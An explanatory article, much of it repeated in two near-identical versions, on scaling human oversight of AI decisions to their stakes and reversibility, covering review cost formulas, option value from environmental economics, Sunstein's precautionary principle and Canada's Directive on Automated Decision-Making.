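# Matching human oversight of AI decisions to their stakes and reversibility

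## What it means to match human oversight to stakes and reversibility

Matching human oversight to stakes and reversibility means giving people a larger part in an AI system's decisions when a wrong decision would do more harm, or harm that nobody could undo. "Human oversight" covers any arrangement that lets a person check, change, stop or undo what an AI system decides or does. For example, a streaming service lets its software recommend films unsupervised, while an officer approves an air strike that software has proposed. Versions of the idea appear in laws, military procedures, rules for medical software and the permission prompts of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as editing files or buying tickets for a user.

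The case for matching oversight to stakes and reversibility begins with the limits of human review. Reviewers cost money, slow things down and can check only so much in a day. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations whose agents work across company boundaries, recommends a maximum load for each reviewer. Once the queue exceeds it, the operator has to slow the system, pause the less important agents or add staff. Most busy systems produce too much for people to check everything, but the worst errors get through if nobody checks anything, so someone has to decide which outputs to review.

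Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission was early to include reversibility in official guidance on how far to involve people in AI decisions. The second edition of its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (January 2020) told companies that the nature and reversibility of harm, along with operational feasibility, may help them decide. A plainer guide the commission published the same year, *Responsible AI Made Easy for Organisations*, uses the example of product recommendations. A customer can ignore a product they don't want, so the harm is slight and the company could leave people out entirely.

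### Three forms of oversight

Under approval before action, a person must agree before a decision takes effect. Engineers often call this human-in-the-loop. In an example from *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025), software screens candidates for a clinical trial, and a researcher confirms each selection against the patient's history and other medicines.

In monitoring with power to stop, also called human-on-the-loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can interrupt it. A driver following satellite navigation is in roughly this position and can ignore a route that leads into a flooded road. In review after the fact, a person checks all decisions or a sample of them after they have taken effect.

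If the person overseeing a system falls asleep, a system that needs their approval waits until they wake up, while one they only monitor carries on. Monitoring therefore depends on the person reacting quickly enough, which approval does not. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) treats real-time oversight as the most consequential kind because the operator can still step in before an output takes effect, but its discussion of self-driving cars adds that the operator needs enough time to react. When a machine finishes in milliseconds, a person with a stop button can only review what it did afterward.

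Sources use the "loop" labels inconsistently. The PDPC calls the satellite navigation case human-over-the-loop. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses "over the loop" for looser oversight that can handle large volumes but detects harm to individuals late. Kandikatla and Radeljić add "human-in-command" for people who hold ultimate authority over a system. Yet their example is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects the software's predictions, which is approval before action. It is safer to ask when the person checks and what happens if they do nothing than to rely on the label.

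Organisations can also combine forms of oversight. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends layering them by stakes, with monitoring as the default and a person in the loop for decisions above a certain value or about vulnerable people.

### What the rules grade

The stakes of a decision are how bad the harm would be if it were wrong, and for how many people. Reversibility is how fully, quickly and cheaply people can undo the effects of a wrong decision once someone notices them. High stakes and low reversibility often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A bank that wrongly freezes ten thousand accounts causes serious harm but can undo most of it within an hour. An embarrassing typo in an email does trivial harm, but nobody can take it back once the email is sent.

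Reversibility depends on the setting as well as the action. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on AI agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) note that a programmer can often revert a failed code change because version control keeps the earlier state. Posting in a community or cancelling a booking also changes other people's circumstances. A click that a tester can reset in a copy of a website may be irreversible on the live site.

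Frameworks differ in what they apply these judgments to. Some grade a whole system, so if a hospital's diagnostic tool is rated high-risk, all its outputs are too. Others grade types of decision. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a theoretical paper on software that reads financial documents, assigns one of five criticality classes according to how the information is used. A date is moderately important in a search index but falls in the top class when it sets a legal filing deadline.

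Still other approaches assess each action separately. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes letting automated policy handle an agent's low-risk, reversible actions and sending a person any that are high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or low-confidence.

A regulator can grade a whole system before anyone switches it on, but the system's trivial outputs then get the same treatment as its serious ones. Grading each action avoids this, but something has to judge the stakes of every action as it comes up. This is usually more software, which can also be wrong. Some schemes combine the two approaches. Kandikatla and Radeljić describe software that processes reports of non-serious side effects in clinical trials. It handles most reports alone under general supervision and passes a case to a person if, for instance, it is unclear whether the side effect is serious.

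Matching oversight to risk can become circular when the risk grade already takes oversight into account. In the PDPC's scheme, a company works out the severity and probability of harm and then picks a level of human involvement. In the 2026 framework for AI agents from IMDA, Singapore's media and communications regulator, an agent's level of autonomy is part of its risk, along with the scope and reversibility of its actions. Each approach makes sense by itself, but under a framework that uses both, a company could promise that a clerk will approve every decision, get a lower risk grade because of that promise, and then no longer be required to have the clerk.

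### When review pays

Suppose a company uses AI to read and pay invoices. The system gets an invoice wrong with probability p, and a wrong payment costs the company L. A clerk who checks payments before they go out stops a share d of the wrong ones, called the catch rate. Each check costs c, including the clerk's time and any delay.

Without the clerk, the expected loss per invoice, meaning the probability of an error multiplied by the harm it would cause, is p × L. With the clerk it falls to p × (1 − d) × L, and the company pays c on top. So the clerk saves p × d × L per invoice, and review pays when

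p × d × L > c.

Suppose an AI system errs on 1% of invoices, a clerk catches half of the errors, and each check costs $2. Checking a $50 invoice prevents an average loss of 0.01 × 0.5 × $50, or 25 cents, so the company should skip it. Checking a $100,000 invoice prevents an average loss of $500, which is far more than the check costs. The system and the clerk are equally accurate in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the stakes, and the break-even point is a $400 invoice.

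*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* proves a slightly more general version. It uses the error rate that remains after review, e, instead of a catch rate. Review has the lower expected loss exactly when the probability that the machine is right is below 1 − e − c/L. In the invoice example, e is 0.5%, because the clerk misses half the errors and the error rate before review is 1%. The company should therefore send a $50 invoice to the clerk if the machine is less than 95.5% likely to be right, and a $100,000 invoice if that probability is less than about 99.5%, so a single confidence cut-off would be wrong for one of them.

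This version also counts the errors reviewers introduce when they "correct" a right answer into a wrong one, as they sometimes do, which the catch rate leaves out. If the clerk adds as many errors as they remove, e is no lower than p, and the check is not justified for an invoice of any size, because a larger L increases the loss from the clerk's mistakes as well as the machine's. The EDPS warns that adding a person does not in itself produce better outcomes. In these terms, high stakes are a reason for review only if the reviewer removes more errors than they add. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) notes that review can get worse when approval requests come too often or under time pressure, so the catch rate is not constant.

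Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) applied the same reasoning to pattern recognition, describing the best rule for when a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, should decline to decide. In the cost-based form given in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, the program should abstain whenever the expected loss from answering exceeds the cost of abstaining. Abstaining could mean ordering further medical tests or passing a caller on to a customer representative, two examples from *Learning with Rejection*. For the invoices, Chow's rule comes to p × L > c, which is the rule above with a clerk who catches every error. The rule requires the program's chance of error on each invoice, but the program can only estimate this, and an overconfident program will keep cases that it should refer.

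Two of the quantities are harder to estimate than the example suggests. The first is p, the system's error rate. When the stakes are high, a company needs a very long error-free record before it can justify dropping the clerk's review. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* calculates that showing an error rate below one in a thousand, with 95% confidence, takes about 2,995 independent cases without a single error. For the $100,000 invoices, review stops being worth its cost only when p falls below $2 ÷ (0.5 × $100,000), or one in 25,000. By the same formula, the company would need roughly 75,000 error-free payments to show that. The true requirement is higher because the formula assumes independent cases, and errors on invoices from the same supplier tend to occur together.

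The other is L. An accountant can price a misdirected payment, but a wrongly refused visa or a missed tumour has no agreed price. The same paper advises expressing L in money only where the evidence supports it, and otherwise using ranked classes of severity. These classes are more or less what tiers are. A framework sorts systems or decisions into a small number of tiers, each with its own duties. Tiers have defects of their own, but they don't require anyone to put a monetary value on harms such as a missed tumour.

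### Reversibility depends on detection

So far every wrong payment has been a total loss. Now suppose that the company sometimes notices the error, perhaps because the real supplier complains, and can get the money back for a cost r. If it notices with probability q, the effective loss from an error is

q × r + (1 − q) × L.

Take the $100,000 invoice again and let recovery cost $100 in fees and staff time. That looks like a highly reversible mistake, since undoing it costs a thousandth of the sum at stake. Whether the company can do without the clerk turns on q:

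| Chance of noticing the error (q) | Effective loss from an error | Average loss that a $2 check prevents | Does review pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100,000 | $500 | Yes |
| 0.9 | $10,090 | $50.45 | Yes |
| 0.99 | $1,099 | $5.50 | Yes |
| 0.999 | $199.90 | $1.00 | No |

Even when the company notices 99 errors in 100, the clerk is still worth paying. Nearly all of the remaining loss comes from the one error nobody notices, so making recovery free would hardly change the answer (the check would still prevent $5 in losses). The company can do without the clerk only when it notices about 99.7% of errors or more. An undo button is worth little to someone who doesn't know that anything went wrong, so a framework that counts an action as reversible because the software could reverse it ignores the more important question of whether anyone will notice the error. With coding agents, for example,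 reverting a bad change is easy, but Zhu and Cai note that a plausible-looking change can introduce security weaknesses that the tests don't cover.

The formula also helps to choose between forms of oversight. Suppose nobody would notice a wrong payment unless the clerk did. If the clerk checks before the money leaves, they prevent an average loss of $500 per invoice. If the clerk makes the same check the next morning, they still find half the errors, but each one now costs $100 to correct, so the check prevents an average loss of $499.50. Review after the fact is therefore better if holding up payments costs the company more than 50 cents per invoice.

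If the payment can't be recovered, the morning check prevents no loss, except perhaps from the next error of the same kind, while approval before action still prevents $500 in losses. By this reasoning, the stakes mostly determine whether a person should check at all, and reversibility determines how late they can do it.

### Why irreversibility matters beyond the size of the loss

In the formulas above, an irreversible error differs from other errors only in the size of the loss. Environmental economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher argued in 1974 that this is incomplete, as did Claude Henry. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests, and proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often.

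Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the model in its simplest form. A landowner can develop or preserve a tract of land in each of two periods. Development is permanent, so developing now removes the later choice. The owner does not yet know how the future benefits of development and preservation will compare, but will find out at the start of the second period. If the owner preserves the land now, they can still develop it later, and will do so only if that turns out to be better. The option value of waiting is the difference in expected benefit between choosing with that information and choosing today based on averages. Fisher shows that it can never be negative.

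For example, an AI system might propose an action that gains 10 if the system has read the situation correctly, which has a probability of 0.6, and loses 12 if it hasn't. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2. This is positive even with the full loss included, so a reviewer who compares acting with never acting would approve.

But suppose that waiting a day reveals the truth and reduces the payoff by 1. The action then goes ahead only in the good case, so the expected value of waiting is 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5. Approving today would be a bad mistake, even though its expected gain is positive.

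If someone can undo the action when it proves wrong, the total loss falls from 12 to 2. Acting at once is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 2 = 5.2, slightly more than waiting. The day's information was worth 4.8, the average loss it would have avoided, but it is now worth 0.8, less than the 1 lost by waiting. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gave the general rule for business investment, which is that a firm should commit only when deferring costs more than the expected value of the information it would gain by waiting.

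Fisher stresses that the result does not depend on risk aversion, so a company that cares only about average profit has the same reason to hold off. According to the OECD's account of cost-benefit analysis, the option to wait has value only if there is uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to gather more information. The last condition is demanding for human oversight. A reviewer who has only the information the machine had, takes ten seconds and makes no enquiries delays the action without learning anything. The pause has value when the reviewer can find out more, for example by phoning the supplier or looking at the patient.

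Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that the original argument also assumes information arrives over time whether or not anyone acts. That assumption fits the supplier's phone call, but it fits less well when the unknown is how often the AI system errs. People learn that mostly by using the system, so a hospital that keeps its new software switched off will know no more about it next year. One way to get the information while still being able to catch early mistakes is staged loosening, which starts with full human review and reduces it as the system builds a record.

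Economists have since debated how far the result extends. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it holds more widely than people had recognised but fails when decision-makers are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another. Approving or refusing a single AI decision is an all-or-nothing choice like the one in Fisher's model, where the argument is strongest.

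### Sunstein's principle and the cost of delay

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein turned option value into a principle for regulators, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, which he set out in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). Under this principle, when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes the payment as a premium for freezing the status quo while new information comes in. Approval before action fits this description closely, because the organisation spends money on wages and accepts delay to keep the decision open a little longer.

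"Irreversible" also has a second meaning, which frameworks for AI rarely separate from the first. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) contrasts economists' concern with flexibility with an ethical concern about losses that differ in kind from anything offered in exchange. Its main example is the extinction of a species, which need not be infinitely bad but which money does not replace. A wrongful death is similar. People who want a human to decide on a lethal strike may have this second meaning in mind. If so, showing that a pause for human review will reveal nothing new does not answer their concern. Sunstein concedes that this conception offers a way of thinking about the problem but does not recommend a particular policy.

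The main objection to the principle is that delay and inaction can be irreversible too. Sunstein points out that because time runs one way, every loss is irreversible in some sense. If a government delays an oil project for five years, the oil is unavailable during that time, and nobody can undo the delay. Precautions can also be sunk costs, and the OECD notes that policy costs may be as irreversible as the damage they are meant to avoid. Kandikatla and Radeljić apply the objection to AI, noting that a required human check can hold up a decision in a medical emergency. If a patient deteriorates while waiting for approval, the oversight has caused irreversible harm.

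I think the objection refutes any flat rule that irreversible actions must wait, but the two-period example can account for it because it already includes a loss from waiting. If that loss rises from 1 to 5, waiting is worth 6 − 5 = 1, less than the 1.2 from acting at once, even though the action is just as irreversible.

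## What it means to match human oversight to stakes and reversibility

Matching human oversight to stakes and reversibility means giving people a larger role in an AI system's decisions when a mistake would do more harm, or harm that nobody could undo. "Human oversight" covers any arrangement that lets a person check, change, stop or undo what an AI system decides or does. For example, a streaming service lets its software recommend films unsupervised, while an officer signs off on an air strike that software has proposed. Versions of the idea appear in laws, military procedures, rules for medical software and the permission prompts of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as editing files or buying tickets for a user.

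The case for matching oversight to stakes and reversibility starts with the limits of human review. Human reviewers cost money, slow things down and can check only so much in a day. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations whose agents work across company boundaries, recommends a maximum load for each reviewer. Once the work exceeds it, the operator has to slow the system, pause the less important agents or add staff. Most busy systems produce more than people can check, but checking nothing lets the worst errors through, so someone has to decide what to check.

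Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) was early to include reversibility in official guidance on how far to involve people in AI decisions. In the second edition of its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (January 2020), the commission told companies that they could consider the nature and reversibility of harm, along with operational feasibility, when making that choice. Its plainer guide from the same year, *Responsible AI Made Easy for Organisations*, uses product recommendations as an example. A customer can ignore a product they don't want, so the harm is slight and the company could leave people out of the process altogether.

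### Three forms of oversight

Approval before action, which engineers often call human-in-the-loop, means that a person must agree before a decision takes effect. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) gives the example of software that screens candidates for a clinical trial, with a researcher who confirms the selections against each patient's history and other medicines.

In monitoring with power to stop, also called human-on-the-loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can interrupt it. A driver following satellite navigation has roughly this role, because they can ignore the route if it leads into a flooded road. In review after the fact, a person checks all or a sample of the decisions once they have taken effect.

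If the person overseeing a system falls asleep, a system that needs their approval waits until they wake up, while one they only monitor carries on. Monitoring therefore depends on speed in a way that approval doesn't. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) treats real-time oversight as the most consequential kind, because the operator can still step in before an output takes effect. In its discussion of self-driving cars, however, it adds that the operator needs enough time to react. When a system finishes in milliseconds, a person with a stop button can only review the result afterward.

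Sources use the "loop" labels inconsistently. The PDPC calls the satellite navigation case human-over-the-loop. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses "over the loop" for looser oversight that can handle large volumes but detects harm to individuals late. Kandikatla and Radeljić add human-in-command, for people who hold ultimate authority over a system, but their example is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects the software's recommendations, which is approval before action. Asking when the person checks and what happens if they do nothing is safer than relying on the label.

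*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends combining forms of human oversight according to the stakes, with people on the loop for monitoring and in the loop for decisions above a certain value or about vulnerable groups.

### What the rules grade

Stakes are how bad the harm would be if a decision were wrong, and how many people it would affect. Reversibility is how fully, quickly and cheaply someone can undo the effects of a wrong decision once anyone notices them. Serious harms are often harder to undo than minor ones, but not always. A bank that wrongly freezes ten thousand accounts causes serious harm, but it can undo most of the damage within the hour. Sending an email with an embarrassing typo does only trivial harm, even though nobody can take the email back.

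Reversibility depends on the setting as well as the action. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on AI agents, point out that a programmer can often revert a failed code change because version control keeps the earlier state. Cancelling a booking or posting in a community also changes other people's circumstances. A click that a tester can reset in a copy of a website may be impossible to undo on the live site.

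Some frameworks make these judgments about a whole system, so if a hospital's diagnostic tool is rated high-risk, every output is too. Others judge each type of decision. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a theoretical paper on software that reads financial documents, assigns information to one of five classes of criticality based on how it is used. A date is only moderately important in a search index, but it falls in the top class when it sets a filing deadline.

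Still other proposals assess each action separately. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes letting automated policy handle an agent's low-risk, reversible actions and sending a person those that are high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or low-confidence.

A regulator can grade a whole system before anyone switches it on, but the system's trivial outputs then get the same treatment as its serious ones. Grading each action avoids this problem, but something has to judge the stakes of every action as it comes up. That is usually more software, which can also be wrong. Some schemes combine the two approaches. Kandikatla and Radeljić describe software that processes reports of non-serious side effects in clinical trials. It handles most reports alone under general supervision and passes a case to a person if, for instance, the seriousness of the side effect is in doubt.

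These frameworks can become circular if they use human oversight both to grade a system's risk and to decide how much oversight it needs. In the PDPC's scheme, a company assesses the severity and probability of harm, then picks a level of human involvement. The 2026 framework for AI agents from IMDA, Singapore's media and communications regulator, counts an agent's level of autonomy as part of its risk, along with the scope and reversibility of its actions. Each approach makes sense by itself. But under a framework that combined them, a company could promise that a clerk will approve every decision, get a lower risk grade because of that promise, and then no longer be required to have the clerk.

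### When review pays

Suppose a company uses AI to read and pay invoices. The system gets an invoice wrong with probability p, and each wrong payment costs the company L. A clerk who checks payments before they go out stops a share d of the wrong ones (the catch rate). Each check costs c, including the clerk's time and any delay.

Without the clerk, the expected loss per invoice, meaning the probability of an error multiplied by the harm it would cause, is p × L. With the clerk it falls to p × (1 − d) × L, and the company pays c on top. So the clerk saves p × d × L per invoice, and review pays when

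p × d × L > c.

Suppose the system errs on 1% of invoices, the clerk catches half of the errors, and each check costs $2. On a $50 invoice, the check prevents an average loss of 25 cents (0.01 × 0.5 × $50), so the company should skip it. On a $100,000 invoice, it prevents an average loss of $500, so it is well worth the $2. The check breaks even at an invoice of $400.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* proves a slightly more general version. It replaces the catch rate with e, the error rate that remains after review. Review then has the lower expected loss exactly when the probability that the machine is right is below 1 − e − c/L. In the invoice example, e is 0.5%, because the machine's error rate is 1% and the clerk misses half the errors. The company should therefore use a higher confidence cut-off for larger payments, sending a $50 invoice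 to the clerk if the machine is less than 95.5% likely to be right and a $100,000 invoice if it is less than about 99.5% likely to be right.

Unlike the catch rate, e also counts the cases where a reviewer changes a right answer into a wrong one. If the clerk adds as many errors as they remove, e is no lower than p, and the check isn't justified for an invoice of any size, because a larger L increases the loss from the clerk's mistakes as well as the machine's. The EDPS warns that adding a person does not in itself produce better outcomes. In these terms, high stakes are a reason for review only if the reviewer removes more errors than they add. The catch rate can also vary. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) notes that review can get worse when approval requests come too often or under time pressure.

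The same reasoning appears in pattern recognition, where Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for when a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, should decline to decide. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* gives a cost-based form of the rule, in which the program should abstain whenever the expected loss from answering exceeds the cost of abstaining. Abstaining can mean ordering further medical tests or passing a caller on to a customer representative, two examples from *Learning with Rejection*. For the invoices, the program should refer one to the clerk when p × L > c, which is the rule above if the clerk catches every error. Chow's rule requires the program's chance of error on each particular invoice. The program can only estimate this chance, and an overconfident program will keep invoices that it should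 refer.

The error probability p is harder to estimate than the example suggests. At high stakes, a company needs a very long error-free record before it can drop the clerk. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* calculates that it takes about 2,995 independent cases without an error to show, with 95% confidence, that an error rate is below one in a thousand. For the $100,000 invoices, review is worth its cost until p falls below $2 ÷ (0.5 × $100,000), or one in 25,000. By the paper's formula, the company would need roughly 75,000 payments without an error to show that p is that low. Invoices from one supplier also tend to go wrong together, so the number needed is actually higher.

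The loss L can be even harder to estimate. An accountant can price a misdirected payment, but a wrongly refused visa or a missed tumour has no agreed price. The same paper recommends expressing losses in money only where the evidence supports it, and otherwise using ranked classes of severity. Tiers are more or less classes of this kind. A framework sorts systems or decisions into a small number of them, each with its own duties. Tiers have their own defects, but they don't require anyone to put a price on such harms.

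### Reversibility depends on detection

So far every wrong payment has been a total loss. Now suppose that the company sometimes notices the error, perhaps because the real supplier complains, and can get the money back for a cost r. If it notices with probability q, the effective loss from an error is

q × r + (1 − q) × L.

Take the $100,000 invoice again and let recovery cost $100 in fees and staff time. That looks like a highly reversible mistake, since undoing it costs a thousandth of the sum at stake. Whether the company can do without the clerk turns on q:

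| Chance of noticing the error (q) | Effective loss from an error | Average loss that a $2 check prevents | Does review pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100,000 | $500 | Yes |
| 0.9 | $10,090 | $50.45 | Yes |
| 0.99 | $1,099 | $5.50 | Yes |
| 0.999 | $199.90 | $1.00 | No |

Even if the company notices 99 of every 100 errors, the clerk is still worth paying. Nearly all of the remaining loss comes from the one error it misses, so making recovery free would hardly change the result (the check would still prevent $5 in losses). The company can do without the clerk only if it notices about 99.7% of errors or more. An undo button is little use to someone who doesn't know that anything went wrong, so a framework that counts an action as reversible because software could in principle reverse it leaves out the main issue, which is whether anyone will notice the error. With coding agents, for example,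 reverting a bad change is easy, but Zhu and Cai note that a plausible-looking change can introduce security weaknesses that the tests don't cover.

The formula also helps to choose between forms of oversight. Suppose nobody would notice a wrong payment unless the clerk did. If the clerk checks before the money leaves, they prevent an average loss of $500 per invoice. If they check the next morning instead, they still find half the errors, but each one now costs $100 to correct, so the check prevents an average loss of $499.50 per invoice. Review after the fact is therefore better if holding up payments costs the company more than 50 cents per invoice.

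If the payment can't be recovered, the morning check prevents nothing, except perhaps the next error of the same kind, while approval before action still prevents $500 in losses. By this reasoning, whether a person should check at all depends mostly on the stakes, and how late they can check depends on how reversible the decision is.

### Why irreversibility matters beyond the size of the loss

In the formulas above, an irreversible error is just one that causes a large loss. Environmental economists, including Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) and Claude Henry (1974), found that this description is incomplete. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry used the example of a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests, and proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often.

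Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the model in its simplest form. A landowner can develop or preserve a tract of land in each of two periods, and development is permanent. The owner does not yet know how the future benefits of development and preservation will compare, but will find out at the start of the second period. Building now removes the later choice, while preserving the land lets the owner wait and build only if that turns out to be better. The option value of waiting is how much more the owner can expect to gain by deciding with that knowledge than by deciding today based on average benefits, and Fisher shows that it can never be negative.

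Suppose an AI system proposes an action that gains 10 if the system has read the situation correctly, which has a probability of 0.6, and loses 12 if it hasn't. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2. This is positive even with the loss counted in full, so a reviewer who compares acting with never acting would approve.

But suppose that waiting a day reveals whether the case is good and lowers the payoff by 1 either way. The action then goes ahead only in the good case, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5. Approving today would be a mistake, even though its expected gain is positive.

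If someone can undo the action when it proves wrong, the total loss is 2 instead of 12. Acting at once is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 2 = 5.2, slightly more than waiting. The day's information is now worth 0.8, the average loss it would avoid, down from 4.8. That is less than the 1 lost by waiting. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, stated the general rule for business investment, which is that a firm should commit only when deferring costs more than the expected value of the information that waiting would bring.

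Fisher stresses that the result does not depend on risk aversion, so a company that cares only about average profit has the same reason to hold off. The delay must also offer an opportunity to gather more information, which the OECD's account of cost-benefit analysis lists as an ingredient alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. This is a demanding condition for human oversight. A reviewer who sees the same information as the machine, has ten seconds and makes no enquiries delays the action without learning anything. The pause has value when the reviewer can learn more, for example by phoning the supplier or looking at the patient.

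Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that the original argument also assumes information arrives with time whether or not anyone acts. That assumption fits the supplier's phone call, but it fits less well when the unknown is how often the AI system errs, because people learn that mostly by using it. A hospital that keeps its new software switched off may know little more about it next year. Staged loosening, which starts with full human review and reduces it as the system builds a record, is one way to get the information while people can still catch the early mistakes.

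Economists have since argued about how far the result extends. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it holds more widely than people had recognised, but fails when decision-makers are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another. The argument is strongest for all-or-nothing choices like the one in Fisher's model, and approving or refusing a single AI decision is such a choice.

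### Sunstein's principle and the cost of delay

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein turned option value into a principle for regulators. Under his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, set out in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), regulators should pay for an "option" to prevent a harm later when the harm is irreversible and they don't know how large or likely it is. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), Sunstein describes the payment as a premium for freezing the status quo while new information comes in. Approval before action fits this description closely, because the organisation pays wages and accepts delay to keep the decision open a little longer.

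The word "irreversible" also has an ethical meaning. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) distinguishes the economists' concern with flexibility from a concern about losses that differ in kind from anything offered in exchange. The extinction of a species is the main example. Such a loss need not be infinitely bad, but money does not replace it. The same is true of a wrongful death. People who want a human to decide on a lethal strike may have this meaning in mind. If so, a calculation showing that pausing for human review will reveal nothing new does not address their concern. Sunstein concedes that this conception offers a way of thinking about the problem but recommends no particular policy.

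The main objection to the principle is that delay and inaction can be irreversible too. Sunstein writes in the same essay that every loss is irreversible in some sense, because time runs one way. If a government holds up an oil project for five years, the oil arrives later than it otherwise would have, and that delay cannot be undone. Precautions can also tie up money permanently, and the OECD notes that the costs of a policy, like its benefits, may be irreversible. Kandikatla and Radeljić apply the objection to AI, noting that a required human check can delay a decision in a medical emergency. If a patient deteriorates while waiting for approval, the oversight has caused irreversible harm.

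This objection refutes any flat rule that irreversible actions must wait. It is weaker against the reasoning behind the principle, because the two-period example already includes a loss from waiting. If that loss rises from 1 to 5, waiting is worth 6 − 5 = 1, less than the 1.2 from acting at once, even though the action is just as irreversible.

Sometimes acting first keeps more options open than pausing does. On climate change, Sunstein contrasts "wait and learn" with "act, then learn", and notes that people who worry about irreversibility want precautions early because postponing them may close off options. The same reasoning applies to fraud detection at a bank. If the software flags a transfer and holds it, staff can release it an hour later, but money that goes through may be gone for good. It makes sense to let the software hold the transfer at once without asking anybody, and to have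 a person review it soon afterwards, since the payment might be the deposit on somebody's house.

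## Canada's directive on automated government decisions

Canada's federal government is unusual in explicitly tying human involvement to reversibility. The *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in April 2019, sorts software that makes or supports government decisions into four impact levels, with impacts described as ranging from "reversible and brief" to "irreversible and perpetual". At the upper two levels, a human must make the final decision. The directive was issued by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the department that supports the cabinet committee overseeing the management of government departments.

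The directive covers administrative decisions, meaning those that affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as whether they get a permit or a benefit. It applies to simple rule-based programs as well as to machine learning. According to the Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it also applies when software only gives an officer a score or a summary, so a department can't avoid the rules by having a person make the final decision. About 97 federal institutions have to comply, but the Canada Revenue Agency and the Canadian Armed Forces do not. National security systems are also exempt, although the Secretariat asks departments that use them to follow as much of the directive as they can.

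### The four levels

The 2023 version of the directive has these main requirements:

| Level | Typical effects of the decisions | Who makes the final decision | Who must approve use of the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little to no impact, reversible and brief | The system may decide alone | No approval required |
| II | Moderate impact, likely reversible and short-term | The system may decide alone | No approval required |
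| III | High impact, difficult to reverse and ongoing | A human | The deputy head |
| IV | Very high impact, irreversible and perpetual | A human | The Treasury Board |

At Levels III and IV, the process must also include specific points for human intervention, so human approval at the end is not enough. Other duties also increase with the level. From Level II, a department must consult a qualified expert about the system and publish the expert's review or a summary of it. At Level IV, it must consult at least two experts.

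Humans play the same part in each decision at Level IV as at Level III. As an extra precaution against irreversible effects, ministers decide whether to use a Level IV system at all, whereas at Level III the deputy head, a department's most senior civil servant, makes that choice. Ministers can consider whether software should handle a type of case without having to read thousands of files.

The latest amendments date from June 2025, according to a government presentation on the website of NAPPO, the North American plant protection organisation. The consultation draft, the Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), keeps the dividing line between Levels II and III but adds duties on both sides. At Levels I and II, staff take part in quality assurance and can override the system, and an assistant deputy minister must approve the system's use. At Levels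 III and IV, people must review the system's output for accuracy and appropriateness. The final text differs from the draft at least in its section numbers, but the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a guidance page updated in May 2026, confirms that human involvement still increases with the level.

The power to override decisions at the lower levels is limited in practice. Staff can only overrule decisions they have seen, and quality assurance usually means checking a sample, often after the decisions have taken effect.

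### How the questionnaire sets the level

The department determines a system's level by filling in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, rather than by comparing the system with the descriptions in the table. It does this at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes live. The questionnaire's 65 risk questions are worth up to 169 points. Questions about data are worth the most (55), followed by questions about the impact of the decision (52). The rest cover the project (22), the system (17), the algorithm (15) and the type of decision (8).

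The department's risk score as a percentage of 169 determines the level. Level I goes up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75%, and Level IV covers anything higher. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department has done to reduce the risks. If it gets at least 80% of those points (62 or more), the tool deducts 15% from the risk score.

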